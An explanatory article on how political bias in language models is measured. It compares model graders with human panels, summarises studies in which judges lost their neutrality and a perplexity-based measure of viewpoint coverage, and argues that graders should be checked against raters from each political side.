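Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the company's own grader with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The two graders agreed on 92% of individual cases but applied the same criterion somewhat differently. Their even-handedness scores differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

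Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar analysis, and Anthropic concluded that models were more consistent than people. That seems right, but two models can agree because they learned similar judgements from similar text. The 85% measures consistency, not whether liberals and conservatives would consider the answers even-handed. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have published a comparison between its grader and people on each side.

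The methods can give very different impressions of the same company's models, as the results for Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok show.

| Test | Who judged | What they judged | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's panel, late summer 2025 | American public | Perceived slant | No noticeable lean | Furthest left |
| Stray and colleagues | Americans on each side | Approval, from 0 to 1 | 0.62 conservative, 0.69 liberal | 0.60 conservative, 0.61 liberal |
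| Dragomir and colleagues | Experts | Average of four criteria, from 1 to 5 | 4.35 (second of eight) | 4.59 (first of eight) |
| Anthropic's test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Even-handedness | 97% | 96% |

The versions and questions differed, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between answers. The tests also measure different behaviour. A model that writes equally good essays for both sides on request would do well on Anthropic's test, but could still lean left when asked whether the country should abolish the death penalty.

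### Graders on questions without consensus

A model may take sides as a grader even if it gives balanced answers when users ask it the same questions. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested this with five models released in 2023 and 2024, using questions with two opposing positions. Each model first answered the questions and could call them debatable. It then judged two short texts, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model. The researchers counted a tie or identical scores as neutral. In a third test, two copies debated the question before a third copy gave its verdict.

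The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each model was neutral when judging than when answering. The questions were controversial, such as whether immigration programmes for people brought to the US as children are good for the country.

| Model | Comparing two texts | Scoring texts separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −84 | −46 | −75 |
| GPT-4o | −79 | −61 | −58 |
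| Llama 3.1 70B | −90 | −55 | −71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −96 | −66 | −35 |
| Mistral 7B | −87 | −68 | −59 |

These drops are large, but a tie is a lot to expect, because the researchers told the judges to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and two texts are rarely equal on all four. A judge can prefer the better-argued text on immigration without supporting its conclusion. Radharapu and colleagues found signs of this in the transcripts, where judges gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to the position taken. Whether the models stayed neutral when answering also depended on the prompt. GPT-4o often picked a side in an early test that had no explicit neutral option.

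The judges showed some signs of consistent leanings. They tended to favour "no" on scientific questions with mixed evidence and relied on constitutional precedent in American political disputes. GPT-4o's share of neutral verdicts also stayed between 33% and 40% whichever model did the debating. The researchers take this as evidence that a judge's stance is inherent, but GPT-4o could have called ties at a steady rate while favouring different sides in different debates.

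The researchers had human answers to the moral, causal and linguistic questions, and judges that gave more consistent verdicts matched those answers less well. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers had selected questions that divided people, and a judge that always picks the same side can't match a divided public. The researchers had no human answers to the controversial political questions, so they couldn't compare the judges' choices on those with public opinion.

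A consistent grader could still cause problems in training. If 60% of people prefer answer A and the grader picks A every time, the reward model's training data will look as if everyone preferred A. Newer graders may behave differently, but developers would have to test them on the questions they care about.

Graders can match people much better when they judge what an answer contains. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEBATEQA*, collected 2,941 debatable questions and several viewpoints on each. To test whether an answer covers these viewpoints, a small language model receives the answer and a request to restate it. The researchers then measure how improbable each viewpoint's text is as the model's reply:

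diversity score = sum, over the viewpoints, of perplexity(viewpoint text, given the answer)

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a lower score means better coverage. On 500 answers to 100 questions, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's judgements, compared with 0.71 for a GPT-4o-based grader. A separate grader that checked whether an answer acknowledged a dispute matched human labels 80% of the time.

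These results are encouraging for narrow tasks, but the scores depend on the choice of viewpoints. GPT-4 extracted the viewpoints from web pages, mostly on domains that the researchers considered trustworthy, and three annotators checked them. One viewpoint in the researchers' example is that extraterrestrials make crop circles. An answer that left this out would get a worse diversity score, although many readers would consider it better.

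### Checking graders against people

Model graders can score thousands of answers whenever a developer updates a model, which no crowd could do at a reasonable cost. But a developer who wants answers that people on both sides consider fair needs to ask those people. Written rules and expert scores can't establish how conservatives react to an answer about abortion, and a model grader's prediction of their reaction could be wrong.

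An overall agreement rate isn't enough for this check. Suppose a grader agrees with 80% of the fairness judgements made by a panel with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. It could agree with each side 80% of the time, or with liberals 95% of the time and conservatives 65%. In the second case, using the grader would give liberals' judgements more influence while appearing to treat both sides equally.

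A modest panel is enough to distinguish these cases. If the agreement rate is about 80%, 250 independent ratings from each side would give each estimate a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. A developer could use the grader for routine tests and repeat the human check when the grader, the rules or the topics change. Having several people on each side rate the same answers would also show how often people agree among themselves, which matters because a grader can't be expected to match a divided group perfectly.

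Raters may reward answers that agree with them, so the developer should record their positions on the issue and report each side's ratings separately. Raters would also struggle to notice what an answer leaves out. Most raters outside Romania would never have heard of its hospital fires, for example, and checking for omissions like that would still require experts.
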